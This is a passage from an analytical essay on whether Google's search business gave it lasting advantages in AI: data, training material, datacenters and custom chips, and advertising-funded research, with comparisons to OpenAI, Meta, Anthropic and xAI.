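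This finding reflects the plaintiffs' failure to prove their claim, and Google held most of the relevant information. But the plaintiffs had about six months to obtain documents and question witnesses, and a large advantage should have shown up on the benchmarks, where Gemini did not stand out.

Click data do reach Gemini's answers through FastSearch, which finds pages for Gemini and relies on RankEmbed. Google users' clicks therefore help determine which pages Gemini reads before it answers.

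In *Did the DOJ already destroy Google's AI Advantage?*, Ten Eyck, writing in 2026 as a Harvard law student, makes the much stronger argument that Google built its AI business on exclusive search data. She thinks the index and click data that the court ordered Google to share would be "invaluable" to rivals such as OpenAI, because they show what information exists and how people look for it. Her best evidence is that Google appealed in January 2026 and warned that sharing the data would badly damage its ability to compete in AI.

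But a company fighting a court order has a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm, and Ten Eyck doesn't address the finding that Google left click data out of pre-training. Her argument is more convincing for AI products that search the web, such as ChatGPT, than for the models they run on.

### Chatbots and coding agents

Chatbots may have their own feedback loop, in which developers learn from conversations, but it would work differently from the one in search. Many people type the same short query into a search engine, so Google can record which result they clicked and show it to the next person. Conversations are longer and seldom repeat word for word, so a developer has to train the model to generalise from one conversation to others.

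Chatbot conversations also give less clear signals than search clicks. A click on the third of ten search results shows which one the user preferred, but a user who closes a chatbot may have found the answer or given up. According to an expert witness at the remedies hearing, Google and its competitors also train on human evaluations, which give developers the clear judgments that ordinary conversations often lack.

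Coding agents, which write and change software for a user, provide better signals. The user keeps the agent's work, corrects it or throws it away, and the program either passes its tests or fails. *Echo*, the paper on learning from users' corrections, predicts that this kind of data will become the main barrier to entry. But a developer can produce some of it without customers, by giving an agent programming tasks that come with automatic tests. The reactions of users who can see that the agent has misunderstood them are harder to imitate.

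Usage figures from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the number of conversations did not decide which company had the best model. OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of the American market at about 85 percent in December 2024, against 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Google estimated that Meta AI had more daily queries than Gemini in March 2025. If volume had been decisive, OpenAI's models would have pulled far ahead and Meta's would have been better than Google's. But the judge found the companies constantly overtaking one another in quality, and Anthropic was among the leaders by late 2026.

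These figures measure how much people used each product, but a smaller number of conversations with expert programmers could be more useful for training than a very large number of casual ones. The figures do show that Google's search audience did little to help it collect conversations.

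## Video, posts, books and news as training material

Models can learn little directly from click records but a great deal from videos, photographs, posts, books and news articles. The big platforms hold or can access enormous quantities of this material.

Whether a rival can get the same material depends mostly on who has the rights to it. A platform owns only what it makes or buys, such as Google's Street View photographs, but it hosts far more. People who upload to YouTube or Instagram keep the copyright, but the terms of service let the company use their work and usually forbid outsiders to copy the site in bulk. News articles, books and most pictures on the web belong to other people. A platform can crawl what is online, but so can anyone else the sites allow.

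### Google's 300 million labelled images

JFT-300M is a dataset of 300 million images that Google built for its own use. The images came from all over the web, but Google produced the labels, which tell a model what each image shows. Its software started with more than a billion pairs of an image and a possible label, then used signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback to keep the 375 million labels most likely to be right. About 20 percent of those were still wrong. The data came from Google's Image Search, so in this case running a search engine did help to make a training corpus.

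Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, measured how much the extra images helped. Most researchers then trained on ImageNet, a public set of about 1.2 million labelled pictures. The Google team trained a standard 101-layer network on JFT for two months, using 50 graphics chips, and then trained it further on ImageNet. The network named the main object in a picture correctly 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the same network trained only on ImageNet. On a test of finding and outlining objects, the best score rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

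As with Bing's click data, each tenfold increase in the number of images added roughly the same amount to performance. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, which raised a 152-layer network's object-detection score by 3 points and a 50-layer network's by 1.9. A company therefore needed computing power to get the full benefit of the data.

Using 250 times as many images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.7 percentage points. The gain would probably have been larger, but the researchers ran out of time and stopped after four passes through the data instead of the planned ten. They also suggested that user feedback had made the labels more accurate, but didn't test how much it contributed.

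JFT remained internal to Google, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of image datasets. Facebook's researchers had a similar resource in Instagram pictures, which they labeled with users' hashtags. Anyone could look at those pictures, but outside researchers could not scrape them.

Google's advantage lasted only a few years. In 2021 OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million captioned images it had collected from the web, so it did not need a search engine to label them. The following year LAION, a German nonprofit, published links to more than five billion captioned images found through Common Crawl. The captions were messier than Google's labels, but there were so many that this mattered little.

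### YouTube

YouTube is much harder to replace. By 2025 its users had uploaded about 20 billion videos. Google confirmed that year that it trained Gemini and its video generator, Veo, on a selection of them. YouTube's terms forbid others to download videos in bulk without permission.

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation of this arrangement on 9 December 2025. In *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, it asked whether Google was giving itself "privileged access" to publishers' and creators' content and so putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage. It was also concerned that Google trained on YouTube uploads without appropriately compensating the people who made them, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* explains. The Commission has yet to prove these suspicions,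 and the case was still open in late 2026.

Google's rivals have obtained some YouTube data anyway. The Pile, a public training dataset that Anthropic has acknowledged using, includes subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. But that is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of YouTube's videos, and subtitles contain the words but not the pictures.

Several companies with strong video generators in 2025 owned video platforms, including Google (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok) and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, which fits the idea that owning a platform helps. But OpenAI and the startup Runway also had good generators without a platform of their own. The platform owners also had money and computing power, so it is hard to tell how much their videos contributed. A language model can also reach the frontier in mathematics or programming without learning from much video.

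### Posts on X, Facebook and Instagram

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the social network X in March 2025, having already used its public posts to train the Grok models. That June, X changed its terms to bar developers who use its data service from training AI models on posts. In principle, this gave xAI exclusive use of a large supply of current conversation. Even so, Anthropic, which has never owned a social network, had better models than xAI in late 2026.

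Meta had much more of this material but used it less than one might expect. It has trained its assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but when it released Llama 3 in 2024, it said the training data contained no Meta user data. Legal caution may be part of the reason. Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts for about a year, until May 2025, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to wait. Still, if Meta had thought its users' posts were the key to a better language model, it would probably have used them where it could.

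The networks have been more obviously useful for reaching customers. Mehta noted that Meta delivers its AI models through Instagram and WhatsApp and that xAI offers Grok through X.

### Reddit and publishers' licences

Reddit doesn't build frontier models, so it had good reason to sell access to its posts. Google reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for that access, and OpenAI signed its own agreement a few months later. Reddit then began to block crawlers from companies that had no agreement, and new Reddit posts disappeared from the results of Microsoft's Bing, while Google and OpenAI kept their access.

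News publishers have made similar deals. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, reportedly stood to receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's services. If OpenAI paid Reddit about what Google did, the two licences would cost it around $110 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the $40 billion it raised in 2025. This is a minor expense for a leading lab, but a small search company or a university could not pay it.

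These licences are not exclusive, and companies without one can sometimes get around restrictions on the content. In 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, alleging that they had taken its posts from Google's results pages.

### Books and the copyright rulings

Developers want books because they are long, carefully edited and cover subjects that web pages treat badly. Almost no frontier developer owns the rights to many of them. Google came closest to having a private supply, because it had scanned more than 40 million books by 2019 for its Google Books search service. American courts had accepted the scanning as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, partly because Google did not make the full texts public. In 2025 Harvard's library released to the public nearly a million books that Google had scanned, all out of copyright.

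Other developers used unlicensed copies, and authors sued them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought and scanned was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and a judge had approved the settlement by July 2026.

In the same month as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it hadn't shown that its model did enough harm to the market for their books. He warned that the ruling didn't cover everything Meta might do with copyrighted work.

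In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on Westlaw's summaries of court rulings. The tool didn't generate text, and it competed directly with Westlaw, so the decision may mean little for chatbots.

German courts have been stricter. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against OpenAI in November 2025 after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. It won another against the music generator Suno in July 2026.

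Under Alsup's ruling, American developers can get books cheaply by buying and scanning them. If second-hand copies cost $10 each, half a million would cost $5 million before scanning, or 1/300 of what Anthropic paid to settle. Any well-funded lab can do this, so Google's head start in scanning books is probably worth less than it was.

If courts come to require licences for training in general, the effect could be the opposite. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that this would favour companies like Google, Microsoft and Meta, which can afford the licences and also have their users' content. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley doubt that anyone could license datasets of this size, because they contain the work of too many people. If they are right, a licensing rule would leave the companies that host content in the strongest position.

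### Publishers' control over AI answers

News publishers need to appear in Google's search results, but many don't want Google to use their articles to write answers that save readers a visit to their sites. For a long time they couldn't have the first without the second, because Google used the pages it crawled for search to produce both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a search tab that works like a chatbot. A setting Google introduced in 2023 let websites keep their pages out of Gemini's training, but it didn't cover the AI features in search. Publishers can block OpenAI's crawler without losing much, so OpenAI has to offer them money.

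The plaintiffs in the American case asked the court to make Google give publishers more choice. Mehta refused, because the request was unrelated to the illegal exclusive contracts and because he thought it would turn an antitrust judgment into regulation.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which let it impose rules because of Google's entrenched market power, without proving a violation. On 3 June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of fine-tuning, a later and narrower stage of AI model training. It also required Google to credit publishers with clear links, and gave the company nine months to comply.

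Google announced an opt-out on the same day and promised that using it would not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*. It made the opt-out available worldwide on 31 August. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that a single switch covers all the AI features and that controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027.

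Keeping the same ranking may not help publishers much when the AI answer appears above the ranked links. In July, the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use Google's AI opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Five French publishers' groups complained to the Commission in October about the launch of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France, but their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

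In November most publishers had still not opted out of Google's AI features. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, told an industry publication that nobody wanted to switch off a large part of their business without knowing how much traffic it brought. One site that did opt out estimated that the AI features had been sending it 21 percent of its clicks, and that its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Losing that share would be a large risk for a publisher, though one site's estimate can't show what others would lose.

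Google had to give British publishers the missing click data by 3 December, and at the start of that month it gave the data to publishers everywhere, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026). Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a small and unrepresentative group of sites and found that most did not. Their pages were appearing more often in AI answers, but on most sites a smaller share of those appearances led to a visit. The data can't show how many readers would have visited without the AI answers.

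Like the blocking of crawlers, the dispute matters mainly for grounding. If many publishers that are the only good source on a subject opted out, Google would have to pay for their work, as OpenAI does, and would lose an advantage that came directly from its position in search.

### Material that rivals could not replace

Video is the clearest case of lasting privileged access, because YouTube's collection is huge, its terms shut out competitors and nobody sells an equivalent. YouTube probably helps Google most with models that generate or understand video. X also restricts access to its posts, but this has brought xAI little visible benefit.

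Developers could buy, scrape or find substitutes for most of the rest. One substitute is synthetic data, which models or other software generate. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned largely from text that larger models had written. Synthetic data work best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and where social posts and news would be of little help anyway. They can't supply recent news, and a developer needs access to a good model to produce them. A company that can afford licences, scanning and the computing time to generate its own data still has little need for a platform's text.

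## Datacenters and custom chips

Google had a great deal of computing power long before it needed much of it for AI. A search company has to copy billions of web pages, build an index from them and answer each query in a fraction of a second, and Google built its datacenters for that work. The datacenters later helped Google in AI, but more in some periods than in others. Two of the field's most influential models, from 2012 and 2017, were each trained on only a few graphics cards.

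### Search and the thousand-machine cluster

A copy of the web doesn't fit on one computer. Google spread its copy across so many cheap, ordinary PCs that some were always failing. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) describes storage software that kept working through these failures, mainly by storing several copies of everything on different machines. The largest cluster at the time had more than a thousand machines and held hundreds of terabytes.

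A year later, Dean and Ghemawat (2004) explained in *MapReduce* how Google ran calculations on such clusters. The programmer writes only two short functions, "map" and "reduce". To build an inverted index, the map function reads a page and records each word with the page's number. The software sorts these pairs by word, and the reduce function turns the pairs for each word into one list of pages. The software also divides the pages among the machines, and when a machine stops responding, it gives that machine's work to another. In August 2004, jobs used an average of 157 machines, and an average of 1.2 machines failed per job.

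The jobs Dean and Ghemawat counted that month used 79,186 machine-days, equal to about 2,550 machines running continuously. Google had rewritten its whole indexing system in MapReduce, and its engineers were already using the same machines for large machine learning problems, eight years before deep learning came to dominate the field. In 2009 Barroso argued in *The Datacenter as a Computer* that engineers should design a whole warehouse of servers as a single machine.

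Google published these ideas, so its competitors could copy the software designs. They still had to buy the machines, and few had a business that needed so many.

### DistBelief

MapReduce was a poor fit for training neural networks. It suits jobs that go through the data once, whereas training makes a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. Google therefore wrote new software, DistBelief, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues presented in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012).

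DistBelief splits training across machines in two ways. It can divide one network among several machines, which exchange only the values that pass between their parts. It can also train many copies of the network at once, each on different examples. Each copy sends its proposed adjustments to a central set of machines, which store the shared parameters, and fetches the latest version from them. The copies don't wait for one another, so each usually works from slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues had little theory to show that this was safe, but it worked remarkably well, and one broken machine no longer held up the rest.

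Google used this approach to train a network with more than a billion parameters, about 30 times larger than any in the published literature. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a related experiment in which a network learned from unlabelled images for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total, or about 1.15 million core-hours.

The alternative was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Neural networks consist mostly of such calculations. But the GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and they lost most of their speed advantage when a network didn't fit. Dean and colleagues used this limit to justify their cluster. Splitting a network across machines sped up large networks more than small ones. A speech model with 42 million parameters, split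 into eight pieces, was only 2.2 times as fast as on one machine. Training many copies at once helped more, and the speech model reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed.

### Two graphics cards, then eight

AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, trained on two graphics cards in five to six days. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they got around the memory limit by putting half of the network on each card and letting the halves communicate only at certain layers. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

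Training AlexNet took at most 288 card-hours. The Google experiment used 4,000 times as many core-hours, and although a graphics card does much more in an hour than a processor core, it doesn't do 4,000 times as much. The two networks had different tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure efficiency. But AlexNet was the network that persuaded the industry to adopt deep learning, and almost any university could have bought the hardware used to train it.

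Even Google's advantage in size did not last long. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks with a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs, and reached 11 billion parameters with 16 machines. They pointed out that other researchers could assemble this equipment much more easily than a Google-sized cluster. Andrew Ng, a co-author, had also worked on DistBelief.

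Google's own most influential AI paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), did not need a cluster either. Its transformer models trained on a single machine with eight GPUs, the base model in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days. Inventing the architecture on which nearly all frontier models now depend therefore did not require a datacenter. These times cover only the final training runs, however, and a company with plenty of machines can run many more failed experiments first.

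### The tensor processing unit

Google began discussing special chips for its datacenters in 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could use such chips could run on spare capacity at almost no cost, and "it's hard to improve on free" (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Google had to own enough machines for its busiest moments, and researchers could use them the rest of the time, which was one of the less visible benefits of running a search engine.

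Google changed its mind about custom chips in 2013, when its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running the neural networks that recognized their speech would require the company to double its datacenters. Google designed a chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it running in its datacenters 15 months later.

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. The first TPU has at its centre a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data enter the grid from one side and pass from unit to unit, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the same number from memory repeatedly, which would use much more power than the arithmetic. The chip also works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are too coarse for most training but usually good enough for inference, which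 means running a finished model. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

On six Google programs, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and Nvidia GPU in Google's datacenters at the time. Google ran this comparison itself and left out Nvidia's Maxwell chips because they lacked the memory protection Google required in its servers. One of the six programs was RankBrain, which helps rank search results.

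The chip made commercial sense because Google's search and voice queries required a huge, steady volume of nearly identical calculations, over which it could spread the high cost of designing the chip. Few other companies had that volume. But this first TPU was only for inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

Later TPUs could train models too. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which added up the computing used for well-known language models, reports that the smaller version of Google's BERT model trained on 16 TPU chips in four days. It also describes an automated search for a better transformer design. Training the base model once took 10 hours on one TPU core, and the search took 32,623 hours, over 3,000 times as long. Owning the chips matters more for this kind of search than for training any single model.

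### Microsoft's trouble with BERT

After about 2020, a clever design and eight GPUs were no longer enough to reach the frontier. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered a language model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage, so developers could estimate how good a larger model would be before building it. This made very expensive training runs much less risky. Only a few companies had thousands of GPUs linked by a network fast enough to train one model, and everyone else had to persuade one of those companies to share.

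Owning a large number of servers didn't guarantee that a company could pursue frontier AI. Microsoft had Bing and one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but in June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far Microsoft was behind Google in model training. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, became public through the US search case against Google.

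Scott's main evidence was BERT. Google had published the design of the large version, but Microsoft needed about six months to train it because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft had trained it, Google had been putting it into products for a year. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

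Microsoft's main obstacle can't have been the number of chips. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* reports that Nvidia could train a BERT model in 3.3 days on 64 GPUs, and Microsoft could easily have bought that many. It lacked software and networks suited to training such models, and people who had done it before. Scott wrote that the deep learning groups inside teams such as Bing's were very small and would need time to learn to work at scale, even with more resources.

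He saw OpenAI as a competitor alongside Google Brain and DeepMind, and said the ambitions of all three were shaping everything from datacenters to programming tools. OpenAI was a startup less than four years old, yet it worried a company with Microsoft's datacenters, which is good evidence that such datacenters were not sufficient.

Nadella replied that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood. Confino (2024), reporting for Fortune, credits the exchange with setting off Microsoft's investment in AI. Scott was arguing for a large investment, so he may have made Microsoft's position sound worse than it was, and most of the four-page email is still blacked out. But the six months spent on BERT is a specific detail that Nadella could easily have checked.

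### From operations to dollars

An estimate of a training run's cost starts with the number of arithmetic operations in it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which made it the largest training run known at the time. Converting that number into a cost requires assumptions about how fast the chips work and what an hour of their time costs.

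1. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that each one averages 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
2. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, which is about 347 million chip-hours.
3. A cluster of 200,000 chips would finish in about 1,740 hours, or 72 days.
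4. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $690 million.

At 30 percent efficiency and $3 an hour, the cost would be $1.4 billion, so the estimate is rough. The contrast with earlier models holds either way. The larger transformer of 2017 took 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 an hour, a rate for a far better chip.

These figures leave out trial runs and other experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

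Since 2020 the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has improved about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together these rates imply that the cost of a frontier training run rises about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. If that continued, a frontier run would cost about 12 times as much after two years, and the equivalent of the $690 million run would cost more than $8 billion.

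### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equal to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own chips, called TPUs, provided the equivalent of nearly 4 million of those H100s, so Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to them. Nvidia supplied most of the capacity of the other four companies.

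These numbers are in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so they don't account for differences in memory and software. They come from company filings and analysts' estimates because firms seldom publish how many chips they have.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a lab rents as the property of the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much five labs were using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

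| Lab | Capacity used, in millions of H100s | 90 percent range | Where the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mostly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

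Google DeepMind was using roughly a third of Google's computing capacity. Search, advertising and YouTube also need chips, and Google rents many to cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI owned almost no chips but may have had slightly more capacity than DeepMind, although the estimated ranges overlap too much to be sure. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. By the end of 2025, a lab could therefore match Google's researchers in compute without owning a datacenter, provided that a cloud company would rent it the chips.

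SpaceXAI is the main exception to the pattern of renting, and it did not grow out of a search business. Its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI datacenter, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. SpaceXAI still does not have the best models, and it now rents out part of its capacity, including to its competitors Anthropic and Google, which has more AI chips than any other company.

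Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American owners. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and both may be substantial. Even so, China produces the best models whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that a developer can get quite close to the frontier with a much smaller share of the hardware.

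### Google's chips in other companies' hands

For most of the TPU's history, outsiders could use one only by renting time in Google's cloud. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google's executives described a change in July 2026. The company was starting to sell the chips as hardware, though it still kept most of them for itself. The outside buyers include Anthropic and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, Meta.

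Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's chip business, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell $84 billion of TPUs directly to customers in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028.

In late October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first big cloud company besides Google to offer them. In its stock market filing, Anthropic tied about $400 billion of its computing commitments to the chips, according to Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026).

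Google refused to supply OpenAI with search results but will supply it with chips. One likely reason is that OpenAI could get chips elsewhere, from Nvidia or from a cloud company that uses Nvidia's, so a refusal would cost Google a sale without doing much to hold OpenAI back. The search index had no equally good substitute. Google still gains from making TPUs, because it doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin on its own machines, but its competitors can now train on the same hardware.

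### Power, memory and packaging

Firms with enough money still have to wait for compute. Epoch AI estimates that a datacenter drawing a gigawatt, about as much as 800,000 American homes, takes around two years to build. By early 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's demand rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later.

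In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the limits on further growth. Packaging here means joining a processor and its memory closely enough for data to move between them at very high speed. Companies that design their own chips still face these shortages. Google's seventh-generation TPU carries 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia's best chips also need, so Google has to compete with other buyers for it.

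Chip supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, half the rate at which training runs are growing. If both trends held and runs didn't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year. Developers have avoided this partly by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027, because a run that lasts too long finishes with outdated methods.

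Labs can still grow by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five leading labs together probably used less than half. Once they use most of it, none of them can grow much faster than chip production does, except by taking capacity from another lab.

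## Advertising profits and the cost of frontier AI

Companies pay for chips, datacenters and researchers long before a model earns money, and in the 2010s few had as much to spare for AI as Google. According to a US court's 2024 ruling against Google, the company's search advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Microsoft's Bing took in less than $12 billion in 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, Google was spending more on datacenters and equipment in three months than it had taken in from search advertising in all of 2014.

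### How profits pay for research

A startup that wants to do AI research for ten years has to go back to investors every year or two. Each time, the investors decide whether the work is going well enough to continue, and they usually want to see customers, or at least a date when there will be some. A company with steady profits can fund the research itself. Its managers decide how much of the year's income to spend on it and tell shareholders afterwards.

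Google's outside shareholders had less say than most because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held shares with ten votes each, which gave them a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Investors who disliked either company's AI research could sell their shares but could not stop it.

Search advertising suited long projects because its income was dependable. Google sells the ads by auction each time someone searches, so it earns more when people search more or when advertisers pay more per click. The exclusive default contracts at the centre of the American case contributed to both. Mehta found that they let Google raise the price of text ads "without any meaningful competitive constraint" and earn monopoly profits, some of which paid for the next round of contracts.

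Google could have afforded its AI research without the illegal contracts. It already had 80 percent of searches before the period the case covered, and Mehta rejected the idea that the contracts were the only reason it stayed dominant. Its profits would probably have been smaller without them, but AI research in those years cost little compared with its income.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain began in 2011 as a part-time project at X, Google's division for risky long-term projects. Google quickly used Brain's work on speech and image recognition in products. Astro Teller, who ran X, later said that Brain had been worth enough to Google to cover the cost of all of X. Google never published separate accounts for Brain, so outsiders can't check his claim.

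DeepMind is a better test, because it had almost nothing to sell and British law requires it to publish accounts. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook, which also relied on advertising revenue, had reportedly tried to buy it too. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018, or roughly $630 million, which was about two days of Google's advertising revenue. It lost another £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

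In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, on revenue of £826 million from other Alphabet companies. The profit, and to some extent the earlier losses, therefore depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay for DeepMind's work. Alphabet was covering the costs whether DeepMind reported a profit or a loss.

During these years DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither had paying customers waiting for it. Venture capitalists of the time probably would not have supported this work on the same scale for so long, so advertising profits were probably decisive for DeepMind. But DeepMind still needed Alphabet's approval. Its leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Alphabet, and the talks failed in 2021.

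Advertising money could fund AI research for years without producing a frontier model. Facebook opened its AI lab in 2013. Thirteen years later, when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg described its Muse Wonder model as "our first frontier model". He may have been underselling Meta's earlier Llama models, which were good, to promote the new one. Still, a startup that took this long would almost certainly have run out of money.

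### OpenAI looks for a rich parent

OpenAI's founders thought Google's money gave it an enormous advantage. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That November Musk warned that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing $1 billion instead.

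OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges but, by its own account, raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is about a fifth of what DeepMind lost in 2018 alone.

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders estimated that the computing power they would need would cost billions of dollars a year. They and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company, then disagreed over who would control it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, suggested to Musk that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Karpathy noted that DeepMind's running costs in 2016, about $250 million excluding computing, were small compared with Alphabet's profit of around $20 billion. He worried that outside investors would push a lab in the wrong direction and that building a product would distract it from research.

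Musk forwarded the email, which proposed that Tesla fund OpenAI, to OpenAI's leaders and called it exactly right. Tesla was a strange choice of funder, since it had lost nearly $2 billion in 2017, and the plan relied on self-driving cars making it rich later. OpenAI rejected the plan, and Musk left its board. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that the lab needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

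Most of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, and each side released the ones that helped its case. But both sides agreed in 2018 that a lab needed billions. Musk was right about the cost but wrong that only a parent company could cover it. Microsoft invested the first billion dollars in 2019, which made OpenAI dependent on a platform's profits, though those profits came mainly from software, not advertising. Other investors put in comparable sums only after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that a lab could attract a huge number of users.

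### Capital spending in 2026

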